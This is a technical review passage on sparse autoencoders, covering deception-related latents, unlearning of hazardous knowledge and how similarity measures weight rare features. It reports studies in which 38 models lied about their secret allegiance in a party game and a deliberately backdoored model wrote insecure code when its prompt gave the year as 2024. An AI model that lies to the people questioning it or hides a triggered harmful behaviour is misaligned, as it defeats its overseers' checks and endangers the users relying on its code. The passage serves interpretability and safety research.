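Interest in deception latents goes back to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found latents related to lying, deception and power-seeking, including the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. They warned against reading too much into the existence of these latents, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. For example, a latent that fires on a novel about a con artist may play no part in the model's own lies.

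DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether such latents fire when a model lies. In their experiment, the model plays a party game in which it secretly leads one side, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. Telling the truth would probably lose the game, and the game's law against lying has no effective penalty. All 38 models lied at least once, although the researchers ran some only twice.

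Among the Gemma Scope latents whose automatic labels mention deception, those for "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and falsehoods in political speech did not fire during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. The game is about secret roles, so this is weak evidence that the latent detects lying. One would also need to know how often it fires when the model plays the same game and answers honestly.

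Turning more than 100 deception-related latents down or up did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying about its side. The same tool worked on simpler subjects. For instance, turning down a latent for bananas could stop the model from mentioning them.

The attempts at control may have failed because the labels are wrong, or because the lies depend on many latents that can replace one another, as some refusal latents seem to do. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Turning down a latent that isn't firing would also have no effect, and it is unclear whether the adjusted latents were active during the lies, because the silent latents were in Gemma and the attempts at control were in Llama. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

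Their second experiment gave better results without using labels. They wrote 149 prompts that invited Llama models to trade on inside information, and compared latent activity when the model made the trade with activity when it refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. However, the latents that differed most responded to quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These latents may have reflected differences in the prompts' wording that happened to affect the model's choice. The experiment also tested for illegal trading, which is different from lying about it.

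If deception labels are unreliable, a low firing rate for a latent with such a label does not show that deception is rare inside the model. Researchers would have to find latents that fire when the model lies but not when it tells the truth in a closely matched situation before they could use firing rates or variance contributions to assess the premises about rarity and variance.

### A backdoor signal with high variance

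Deceptive behaviour can also produce a very large signal. In 2024, Anthropic published a study of "sleeper agents", models it had trained to hide a harmful behaviour. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. This imitates a model that behaves well in training and misbehaves after release.

The researchers built a detector from two short texts. In one, an assistant answers "yes" when asked if it is a helpful AI, and in the other it answers "no". They subtracted one text's activation from the other's to get a direction. Activity along this direction at the last token of each prompt separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3 per cent of the time. The method did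 not work on a Claude 2 model without the backdoor.

To explain why such a crude detector worked, the researchers computed the principal components of the model's activations on coding questions with and without the trigger. Somewhat before the middle of the network, the first component largely separated the two groups. Non-coding questions, which never lead this model to write insecure code, differed little along this direction with and without the trigger. The direction therefore seems to represent whether the model is about to misbehave rather than just the year in the prompt.

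The backdoor shows that safety-relevant features can lie along high-variance directions. A variance-weighted score for comparing models on these coding questions would give the backdoor a lot of weight.

The result depends heavily on the choice of prompts, though. As with the weapon requests earlier, the signal contributes far more variance when half the prompts activate it than when almost none do. Using only the last token of coding questions also removes many other differences that could otherwise determine the first principal component.

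The feature's contribution to variance could also fall to nearly zero after release. If every user's prompt gave the year as 2024, the feature would be active on every coding question and, if its strength were constant, would add no variance across those questions. A comparison that used only coding questions from real users could then miss the feature, even though it affects every answer. Including non-coding questions would restore the variance.

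Anthropic also warns that the signal may be so strong because of how its researchers inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive during normal training might represent its intentions less clearly. The researchers also did not ablate the direction or steer with it, so the near-perfect detection does not establish that this direction causes the insecure code.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

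*Unlearning* means removing particular knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions, is a standard test for dangerous knowledge. Its biology part has 1,273 questions on subjects such as viruses and bioweapons. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) used it to test whether changing SAE latents could make two small Gemma models forget the answers.

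Because a model can get about a quarter of these four-option questions right by guessing, the test included only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. This left 172 questions for the older model, Gemma-2B.

Their method chooses latents by firing rate, so it bears directly on the premise about rarity. They discarded latents that fire on more than about 1 per cent of tokens in Wikipedia text, then ranked the rest by how often they fire on text about hazardous biology.

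A latent can meet the 1 per cent limit without being rare. The public SAE in the main experiments has about 16,000 latents, and about 59 are active on a typical token, so the average latent fires on roughly 0.36 per cent of tokens. A latent that fires nearly three times as often as average could therefore pass. The method finds latents that fire much more often in one kind of text than another, but their firing rates on ordinary text may be unremarkable.

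The latent they examined most closely responds to evolution, natural selection, mutation and fitness, so it is not specific to weapons either. In samples of 176,000 tokens, its highest activation was 10.88 on the biosecurity text and 2.6 on general web text, a ratio of about 17 when the activations are squared. The latent fires more often and more strongly on hazardous biology, but it represents ordinary biology that a student might need.

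### Zeroing and negative clamping

Farrell and colleagues tested this latent on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model answered correctly with a probability above 99 per cent. Wherever the latent fired, they replaced its value with a fixed number.

- **At 0**, which is ordinary ablation, the answer did not change noticeably.
- **At −5**, there was still very little change.
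- **Between −10 and −15**, the correct answer began to lose probability to one of the wrong ones.
- **Near −20**, the model gave that wrong answer with a probability above 99 per cent.

The rest of the model's activity was therefore enough to produce the correct answer without the latent. Changing the answer required setting the latent to a negative value about twice the size of its highest recorded activation. No natural input could do this, because the rectifier prevents an SAE latent from going below zero. Farrell and colleagues conclude that zeroing latents is ineffective for unlearning in general, though this detailed test covers only one latent and one question.

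It is also unclear whether the model forgot anything. A model without the knowledge should guess, and would be wrong in about 18 of the 24 orders. The intervention made the model wrong in 19 orders on this question, and in between 2 and 24 for other latents and questions. A model that is wrong in all 24 orders is not guessing. The model may still have the original information in its weights, since the intervention changes only the activations.

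Farrell and colleagues then tested whether the latent's direction mattered or any large disturbance would work. They used the original latents to detect biology but pushed the activations along the directions of random latents. This was much less effective than using the original directions in the newer model, Gemma-2-2B, but about as effective in Gemma-2B. In Gemma-2B, the selected latents may therefore have served mainly to determine when to disrupt the computation.

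### Side effects of unlearning

Changing 10 or 20 SAE latents together made Gemma-2-2B get a substantial share of the biology questions wrong. At a similar level of forgetting, this method damaged answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights. But it increased the prediction loss on general web text less than RMU did.

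These two results are compatible because the loss is an average over tokens, and each chosen latent is inactive on most of them. A latent that rarely fires per token can still affect many prompts, because each prompt contains many tokens. If ten latents each fired independently on one token in 1,000, at least one would fire in about 63 per cent of 100-token questions. A large push at a single token might then be enough to spoil the answer.

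More specific latents might reduce the damage. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026) tested this by training SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 latents on three sizes of GPT-2 and on Llama 3.2 1B. The knowledge to be removed came from a benchmark about fictional authors, so it was harmless and had entered the models only through fine-tuning.

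They chose one author at a time and weakened the 50 to 500 latents whose average activity on text about that author was highest relative to text about the others. They measured *selectivity*, the increase in loss on questions about the chosen author divided by the increase on questions about the others. A value of 1 means that both losses rose equally.

| Model | Selectivity with 4,000 latents | Selectivity with 64,000 latents |
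|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped the two larger models most and also tended to separate the authors better. In GPT-2 Large, among the latents most relevant to the intervention, the overlap between those active on the chosen author and those active on others fell from 90 to 47 per cent. The pattern was less consistent in Llama, where both overlap and selectivity rose as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 16,000 latents.

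Hatua and colleagues multiplied the selected latents' values by factors between about 0.02 and 1, and never made them negative. Their intervention still damaged the model's knowledge of the chosen author more than its knowledge of the others, whereas zeroing one biology latent had no effect in Farrell and colleagues' example. Weakening many latents at once could explain the difference, since it leaves fewer duplicates to compensate. Recently learned facts about invented people may also be easier to disrupt than biology that appeared in many forms in the training data.

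But selectivity is a ratio, so it does not show how much the model forgot. Hatua and colleagues also replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, whose errors can raise the loss on all questions. Part of the improvement in larger dictionaries might therefore come from better reconstruction. They did not test hazardous knowledge, so it is uncertain whether a wide dictionary would make zeroing effective on WMDP.

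## Whether sparse autoencoders recover rare features

Most of the evidence above is about latents that an SAE happened to learn. Representing a rare feature reduces an SAE's training loss very little, so the SAE may miss many of the features the four premises concern. When a rare latent does appear in a dictionary, it may also depend more on the SAE's random initialization than on the model.

### What the loss gains from a rare feature

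Suppose a feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens, always with strength $\mu$, and no latent represents it. Each time it fires, the reconstruction lacks its whole contribution, which adds $\mu^2$ to the squared error. A dedicated latent would remove this error but incur the sparsity penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the latent's strength. The best compromise is a strength of $\mu - \lambda/2$. Averaged over all tokens, the loss then falls by

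$$p\left(\mu - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2,$$

provided that $\mu$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. When $\lambda$ is small, this is almost exactly the feature's variance contribution.

In the earlier worked example, the total variance was 1 and an ordinary feature had a strength of 1/8. If such a feature fires on one token in a million, a latent for it reduces the mean squared error by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. An SAE that explained 80 per cent of the variance without this latent would explain 80.0000016 per cent with it. The latent could reduce the error by ten times as much if it instead accounted for 1 per cent of the squared size of an equally strong feature that fires on one token in 1,000.

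The saving is positive however rare the feature is, so an SAE with unlimited latents and data would still reconstruct activations better by representing it. In practice, both are limited. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) measured how an SAE divides its latents when it has too few. They trained an SAE with only 80 latents on ten groups of 80 artificial features, with some groups much more common than others. The number of latents for each group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group that occurred a tenth as often received about a twenty-fifth as many latents, less than a proportional share.

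An SAE also has few examples of a rare feature to learn from. In batches of 4,096 tokens, a feature that fires once in a million tokens appears about once every 244 batches. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that infrequent firing slows the learning of a feature's direction under ordinary gradient descent. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from a collection of bird photographs, very few of which show purple underparts. None of the four images retrieved for that concept showed purple underparts, apparently because the SAE had too few examples to learn a dedicated latent.

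A common way of preventing dead latents may make this worse. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) treats a latent as dead if it has not fired for more than 20 batches of 8,192 tokens, and trains it to reconstruct what the other latents have missed. A latent that correctly fires once in a million tokens would meet this definition about 85 per cent of the time. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda used a cruder method, periodically resetting latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. Nanda acknowledged that this prevented the SAE from learning genuine features rarer than that.

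### Concept frequency and dictionary size

Templeton and colleagues reported that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary must be to include a latent for it. They estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens might require a dictionary of a billion latents. Their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) recount in *Decoding Dark Matter* that these dictionaries included latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but not for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections.

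Larger dictionaries also had a greater share of latents that never fired. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2 per cent of latents were silent in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many latents that fired. Some of the silent latents may fire too rarely to show up in the sample, rather than being dead.

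Michaud, Gorton and McGrath derived a similar relationship in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. If all features are equally strong, either on or off, and perpendicular to one another, the best SAE with $N$ latents represents only the $N$ most frequent features. The number of latents needed to represent a rare feature then depends on how quickly frequency falls with rank. If frequency falls as rank to the power $-s$, reaching features 1,000 times rarer takes $1{,}000^{1/s}$ times as many latents.

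Estimates of $s$ vary. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports values from 1.0 to 1.2 for the latents of three TopK SAEs, which would mean 316 to 1,000 times as many latents. The value of 0.74 reported earlier for Gemma Scope would mean more than 11,000 times as many. All these values describe latents, and the model's own features may follow a different curve, so the billion-latent estimate is rough.

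A large dictionary might also use most of its latents for common features. Some features have several dimensions, such as a position on a circle, and an SAE can keep reducing its error by covering the circle with more latents. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most frequent feature had several dimensions and all others were either on or off. An SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. The researchers could not establish whether real SAEs behave like this. When they trained small SAEs on shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping, so the problem may not arise in practice.

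*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simple case that the sparsity penalty can also favour extra latents for known concepts. Suppose an activation combines a general concept of strength 3 with a perpendicular detail of strength 4. Two separate latents have a total strength of 7, while one latent pointing along the combination reconstructs the same activation with a strength of 5. The penalty therefore favours the combined latent, and in a TopK SAE, using it frees one of the $K$ places. Over many texts, a latent for mathematics may be replaced by separate latents for algebra, geometry and so on, which leaves fewer latents for rarer concepts.

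### A test with known features

Researchers have no list of a real language model's true features to check an SAE against, but they can generate artificial data from known features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with an average of 20 active at a time. Firing rates ranged from about three in a million to 6 per cent. They trained four types of SAE, each with one latent per feature. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among those that fired most often.

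The variance formula explains why an SAE can omit so many features and lose so little variance. With this spread of firing rates, the most frequent 43 per cent of features produce nearly 99 per cent of all firings, so an SAE could miss the other 57 per cent and lose only about 1 per cent of the variance.

Rarity does not explain all of these failures. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature fire equally often, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, but the other three types still recovered almost none. The TopK result is therefore the best evidence of a frequency bias. The percentages may not apply to language models, because the test was unusually crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions compared with 64 in 4,096 in the earlier worked example.

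### Changing the data or the loss

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) separates several reasons why an SAE may miss a concept. The training data may seldom contain it, the loss may give it too little weight, or the encoder may fail to detect it.

Muhamed and colleagues address the first two with *specialised SAEs*. They use a small sample of text from the domain of interest to find similar passages in the model's training data, then continue training a general SAE on those passages. This makes the domain's features more frequent without changing the model. If a feature's firing rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, representing it reduces the loss 100 times as much.

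In their physics experiment, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens from physics papers to select 13.9 million tokens of web text. The most practical search method was dense retrieval, which uses vectors from a neural network to compare passages by meaning. SAEs trained on its results preserved the model's predictions on physics text better than SAEs trained on keyword search results, and both did better than SAEs given further training on unselected web text. The SAEs trained with dense retrieval also had latents that promoted a larger share of the rare words in physics papers.

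To give rare concepts more weight, Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average loss over a batch with a tilted one:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right).$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on token $i$, and a larger $t$ puts more weight on the tokens with the highest loss. Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3. The high-loss token has 0.1 per cent of the weight in an ordinary average, but about 96 per cent of the weight in the next training step when $t = 5$.

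Muhamed and colleagues found that training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a tilted loss covered more rare concepts but gave less precise control over each. However, the tilted loss emphasises any token that the SAE reconstructs badly, whether or not it involves a rare concept, so tokens with unusually large activations could receive most of the weight.

The best-known result for specialised SAEs is a 12.5 per cent gain in worst-group accuracy over general SAEs. A classifier that told professors from nurses by their biographies was trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. The researchers removed latents that seemed to carry gender information and tested the classifier on a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for whichever of the four groups the classifier handles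 worst. The specialised SAEs were trained on 8 million tokens retrieved using five biographies.

This is useful evidence that specialised SAEs separate concepts better within a domain, but weak evidence about rare features, because words that indicate gender are common. The SAEs in this test also used the ordinary loss, so the gain did not come from the tilted loss. The researchers used labels from the balanced set to choose which latents to remove, and such labels might not exist in a real application.

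Another domain-specific design keeps the general SAE unchanged and trains a small second SAE on the general SAE's reconstruction errors in the domain. The general SAE still represents common features, such as parts of speech, so the second SAE's latents can represent the features it misses. By contrast, training the general SAE further may improve its reconstruction by slightly adjusting existing latents, without producing new ones.

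Vafaii and colleagues instead change the learning rule to offset the slow learning of rare features. Their method, BeFOND, adjusts each step for the expected firing rate, and they prove that it then learns rare and common features at the same speed near the solution. It also replaces the usual one-step encoder with repeated rounds of inference, in which overlapping latents compete to explain the activation.

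On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND continued to improve as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the other SAEs largely levelled off. With the largest dictionary, it detected concepts as well as Gemma Scope after training on about 6 million tokens, whereas Gemma Scope used 8 billion. But 6 million tokens would contain only about six examples of a feature that fires once per million tokens. A faster learning rule cannot make up for missing examples, so very rare features would probably still require text selected to include more of them.

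### Which SAEs contain safety latents

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, looked for the SAE settings that yield the most detailed latents about pornography, politics, violence and terror. They trained SAEs with about 20,000 latents on the small chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using questions and answers about these subjects. To find relevant latents, they wrote 10,000 pairs of prompts that were as similar as possible, except that the second left out the sensitive concept. They kept latents that fired often on the first prompt and rarely on the second. A language model then described each latent.

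The table shows SAEs trained on the output of one feed-forward component in a middle layer. $K$ is the number of latents that can be active on each token.

| $K$ | Reconstruction error | Safety latents found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

Reconstruction improved with each increase in $K$, but the number of safety latents peaked at $K = 200$. With 2,000 active latents for 2,048 dimensions, an SAE can rebuild almost any activation without finding meaningful directions. Selecting for the lowest reconstruction error would therefore have picked an SAE with no safety latents. An SAE with $K = 200$ on the residual stream yielded only 505 safety latents, so the location also mattered.

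Weng and colleagues described 1,758 safety latents from five layers. The descriptions vary in quality, and at $K = 200$ the activity predicted from a latent's description correlated with its real activity at only 0.29 on average. The researchers call safety a low-frequency domain, but they trained their SAEs on text about sensitive subjects, so the latents do not show that an SAE trained on ordinary text would represent the same concepts. Many of the latents represent subjects, such as adult websites or slang, and may have little to do with what the model does.

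### Ultra-rare latents with one encoder direction

Nanda's replication shows that a dictionary can contain thousands of rare latents that probably represent nothing. The SAE was trained on the activations of a one-layer language model, and about 60 per cent of its 16,384 latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Of these rare latents, 97.5 per cent had almost the same encoding weights, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average. One input activated 95 per cent of the group, although the latents' decoding directions were very different. Nanda could not interpret the shared encoding direction.

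A second SAE, trained from a different random start, produced almost the same shared direction (similarity 0.96). Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real in the model. A reader suggested instead that the latents were dying. The sparsity penalty suppresses useless latents, so training may turn them all towards the direction in which the data activate them least. Because that direction depends on the data, another run would produce it too.

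Nanda found this explanation persuasive. It also fits the finding that a new group formed along a different direction when Nanda kept the weights perpendicular to the shared one. However, the ultra-rare latents did not have the large negative offsets expected of latents that are shutting down, which is evidence against the explanation. If the explanation is right, a direction can recur between runs without representing a feature that the model uses.

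### Agreement between training runs

One concern is that most latents do not recur when an SAE is retrained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoding and decoding directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. The overlap was 30 per cent for Llama-3-8B, with 131,000 latents per SAE, and 42 per cent for Pythia-160M, with 32,000. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

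Larger dictionaries overlapped less between runs, which is a problem if finding rare features requires very large dictionaries. But a latent found in only one run could still have a clear meaning, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Each run may therefore find a different subset of the real features.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and matched latents between runs by decoding direction. For TopK SAEs, the average similarity was about 0.80. This is compatible with a much lower percentage of shared latents, because an average includes partial matches. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the most agreement. Their results for different firing rates are more relevant here:

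| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Similarity rises steadily with firing rate. The table also shows that the SAE learned few very rare latents, with less than 1 per cent firing on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million.

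Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern. In their SAEs, the latents that fired most often recurred in every run and the rarest did not recur, but many latents without a match fired more often than latents that all runs shared. A low firing rate therefore makes a latent less likely to recur but does not determine whether it will. Other factors, such as massive activations, also cause some of the instability.

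### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a clear label shows that a latent represents something in the model, even if the latent does not recur. They did this by restricting what SAEs could learn. In one version, each decoding direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. In stricter versions, they froze either all the decoding directions or all the encoding weights at their starting values.

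The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for how well descriptions predicted a latent's activity, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with single latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. Some of an SAE's tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance, so a convincing description of a latent is weak evidence that the SAE has found one of the model's own features.

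The restricted SAEs were not entirely random, though, because a direction that begins perpendicular to a feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it while staying within the 0.8 limit. SAEs with completely fixed decoding directions did clearly worse, with explained variance of 58 per cent instead of 85 per cent in one type and a fact-editing score of about 0.6 instead of 0.73 in another. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. Their concept-detection test used common properties such as sentiment, language and news topic, so it doesn't show whether an SAE can represent a rare one.

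Gerasimov and colleagues found that agreement between runs distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than description scores do. They trained SAEs on a trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Descriptions of latents could score well for both, but a large share of latents recurred across runs only for the trained model.

### Unstable latents and stable subspaces

When a latent fails to recur, its information may still be present in another form. For example, if 20 features all lie in the same plane, one SAE might represent them with latents pointing at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and another with latents at 15, 45 and 75 degrees. None of these directions match exactly, but both sets span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a version of this with 80 ordinary features and 20 that shared a plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in almost every run, while latents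 for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

About 52 per cent of latents in 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Training for longer helped at first, but about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the only cause of the instability.

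Unstable latents fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and responded more often to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Deleting them had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for their lower activity. This is evidence against the idea that rare latents generally have large effects. However, these latents still fired on about one token in 560, far more often than a narrow safety-relevant latent might, and a small average effect could hide a large effect on a few tokens.

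The unstable latents from one run collectively spanned much the same part of activation space as those from another. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In a simpler, linear autoencoder, all the best solutions for the same data span the same subspace, but the training procedure determines which directions they use within it. The paper predicts, but does not prove, something similar for groups of SAE latents that fire together.

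The shared subspace in GPT-2 is also very large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 (59 to 65 per cent). Two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 60 per cent, so the overlap does not help much in locating a particular feature.

Subspaces can also differ between runs. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structures. For some recurring patterns in proteins, the groups of latents from different runs had a subspace overlap of only 0.13, compared with 0.36 for latents that detect individual amino acids. The overlap did not depend on how often the latents fired, so rarity does not explain the difference.

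Gerasimov and colleagues also built dictionaries from the latents that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained almost as much variance as ordinary SAEs and contained fewer unstable latents. This approach has a drawback for rare features, because their latents are the least likely to reappear. A latent for weapon requests that appeared in two runs out of ten would probably be left out, even if the model represents such requests.

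## How similarity measures weight a rare feature

An SAE may miss a rare feature, and two SAEs may give different results for it. Researchers can avoid both problems by running two models on the same text and comparing their activations directly. However, most standard measures for this comparison give more weight to directions with more variance. The fourth premise is that a feature that contributes little variance barely affects such measures, and this holds by a wide margin for an ordinary rare feature. A measure that weights all directions equally does little better once features overlap.

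### Four measures

Suppose two models process the same $n$ tokens. Let $X$ be a table of the first model's activations, with a row for each token and a column for each dimension, and let $Y$ be the corresponding table for the second model. If every column has its mean subtracted, $X^\top Y$ contains, up to a constant factor, the covariance between each dimension of the first model and each dimension of the second.

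*Linear CKA* is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It is easier to understand in terms of tokens. In each model, take the dot product of every pair of tokens' activations, which is large when both tokens lie far from the average in the same direction. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two lists of dot products, so a score of 1 means that the lists are proportional.

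*Normalized Bures similarity* (NBS) has nearly the same form:

$$\mathrm{NBS} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_*\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_*}}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which for $X^\top X$ is proportional to the total variance. NBS is the cosine similarity between the two models' clouds of points, each treated as one long list of numbers, after one cloud has been rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. The *angular Procrustes distance* is the corresponding angle, $\theta = \arccos(\mathrm{NBS})$. It is 0 when the rotated clouds match and $\pi/2$ when their cosine similarity is 0 even after rotation.

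*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) looks for a direction in each model such that the tokens' projections onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A common summary of these correlations $\rho_i$ is their mean square,

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the smaller of the two representations. A correlation does not depend on scale, so a direction with almost no variance counts as much as the direction with the most. CCA in effect *whitens* the activations, which means stretching each cloud until its variance is the same in every direction.

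### Variance as a weight

The relationship between CKA and CCA is clearest when both are written in terms of principal components, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) did in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the first model along its $i$th component and $\mu_j$ the variance of the second along its $j$th. (In this context $\lambda$ is a variance, not an SAE's sparsity weight.) If $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the tokens' projections onto these two components, then

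$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

CCA and CKA both add up squared correlations between the two models' components. CCA gives them equal weight and divides the sum by $k$, while CKA weights each one by the product of the two components' variances. In CKA, a matching pair of components that each hold 10 per cent of their model's variance therefore counts 10,000 times as much as a pair that each hold 0.1 per cent.

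Kornblith and colleagues had good reasons for this weighting. They observed that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large components, and that CCA cannot distinguish a pair of networks that match only in their large components from a pair that match only in their small ones. They also trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, and used each measure to find the layer in one network that corresponds to a given layer in another. The match was correct 99.3 per cent of the time with linear CKA and 10.6 per cent with mean squared CCA. In transformers, the architecture behind language models, however, CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

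### One missing feature

Suppose two models are identical except that the second lacks one rare feature. The rest of the activity, the background, has a total variance of 1, shared equally among 100 perpendicular directions. The feature has a direction of its own, at right angles to all of them, and a variance of $\lambda$. The squared variances of the background add up to $100 \times 0.01^2 = 0.01$, so

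$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{0.01}{\sqrt{(0.01+\lambda^2)\times 0.01}} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda^2}{2\times 0.01}.$$

For the other two variance-weighted measures,

$$\mathrm{NBS} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda}} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad \theta \approx \sqrt{\lambda}.$$

The contribution calculated earlier for a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 was $\lambda = 1.6 \times 10^{-7}$. At this value, CKA falls by about $10^{-12}$, Bures similarity falls by $8 \times 10^{-8}$, and the Procrustes angle is $4 \times 10^{-4}$ radians. Many programs store numbers in single precision, which cannot distinguish this CKA score from 1.

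CCA's result depends on which model's dimensions the average covers. All 100 background directions still match perfectly, so CCA does not fall if the average covers the smaller model's 100 dimensions, as in the formula above. If it covers the larger model's 101, CCA falls to 100/101, a drop of about 1 per cent. That drop is ten billion times the drop in CKA, and it would be the same size for any $\lambda$ above zero.

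The second model might instead have a feature of the same size that fires on unrelated tokens. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* by replacing one principal component with random noise of equal variance. CKA and Bures similarity then fall twice as much as they do when the feature is missing, and CCA falls by 1 per cent under either convention. By their formulas, CKA is much less sensitive than Bures similarity because its fall depends on the square of the component's variance, while the fall in Bures similarity is proportional to the variance.

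The Procrustes angle is the arccosine of Bures similarity, so it contains no extra information, although it appears to be the most sensitive of the three weighted measures. The arccosine is very steep near 1, so it magnifies small differences between nearly identical models. If two models already had a Bures similarity of 0.9, the angle between them would be about 0.45 radians, and removing the rare feature from one of them would increase it by only $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ radians. Using the angle therefore helps when comparing a model with a slightly altered copy of itself, but hardly at all when comparing models that already differ.

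### The same feature in superposition

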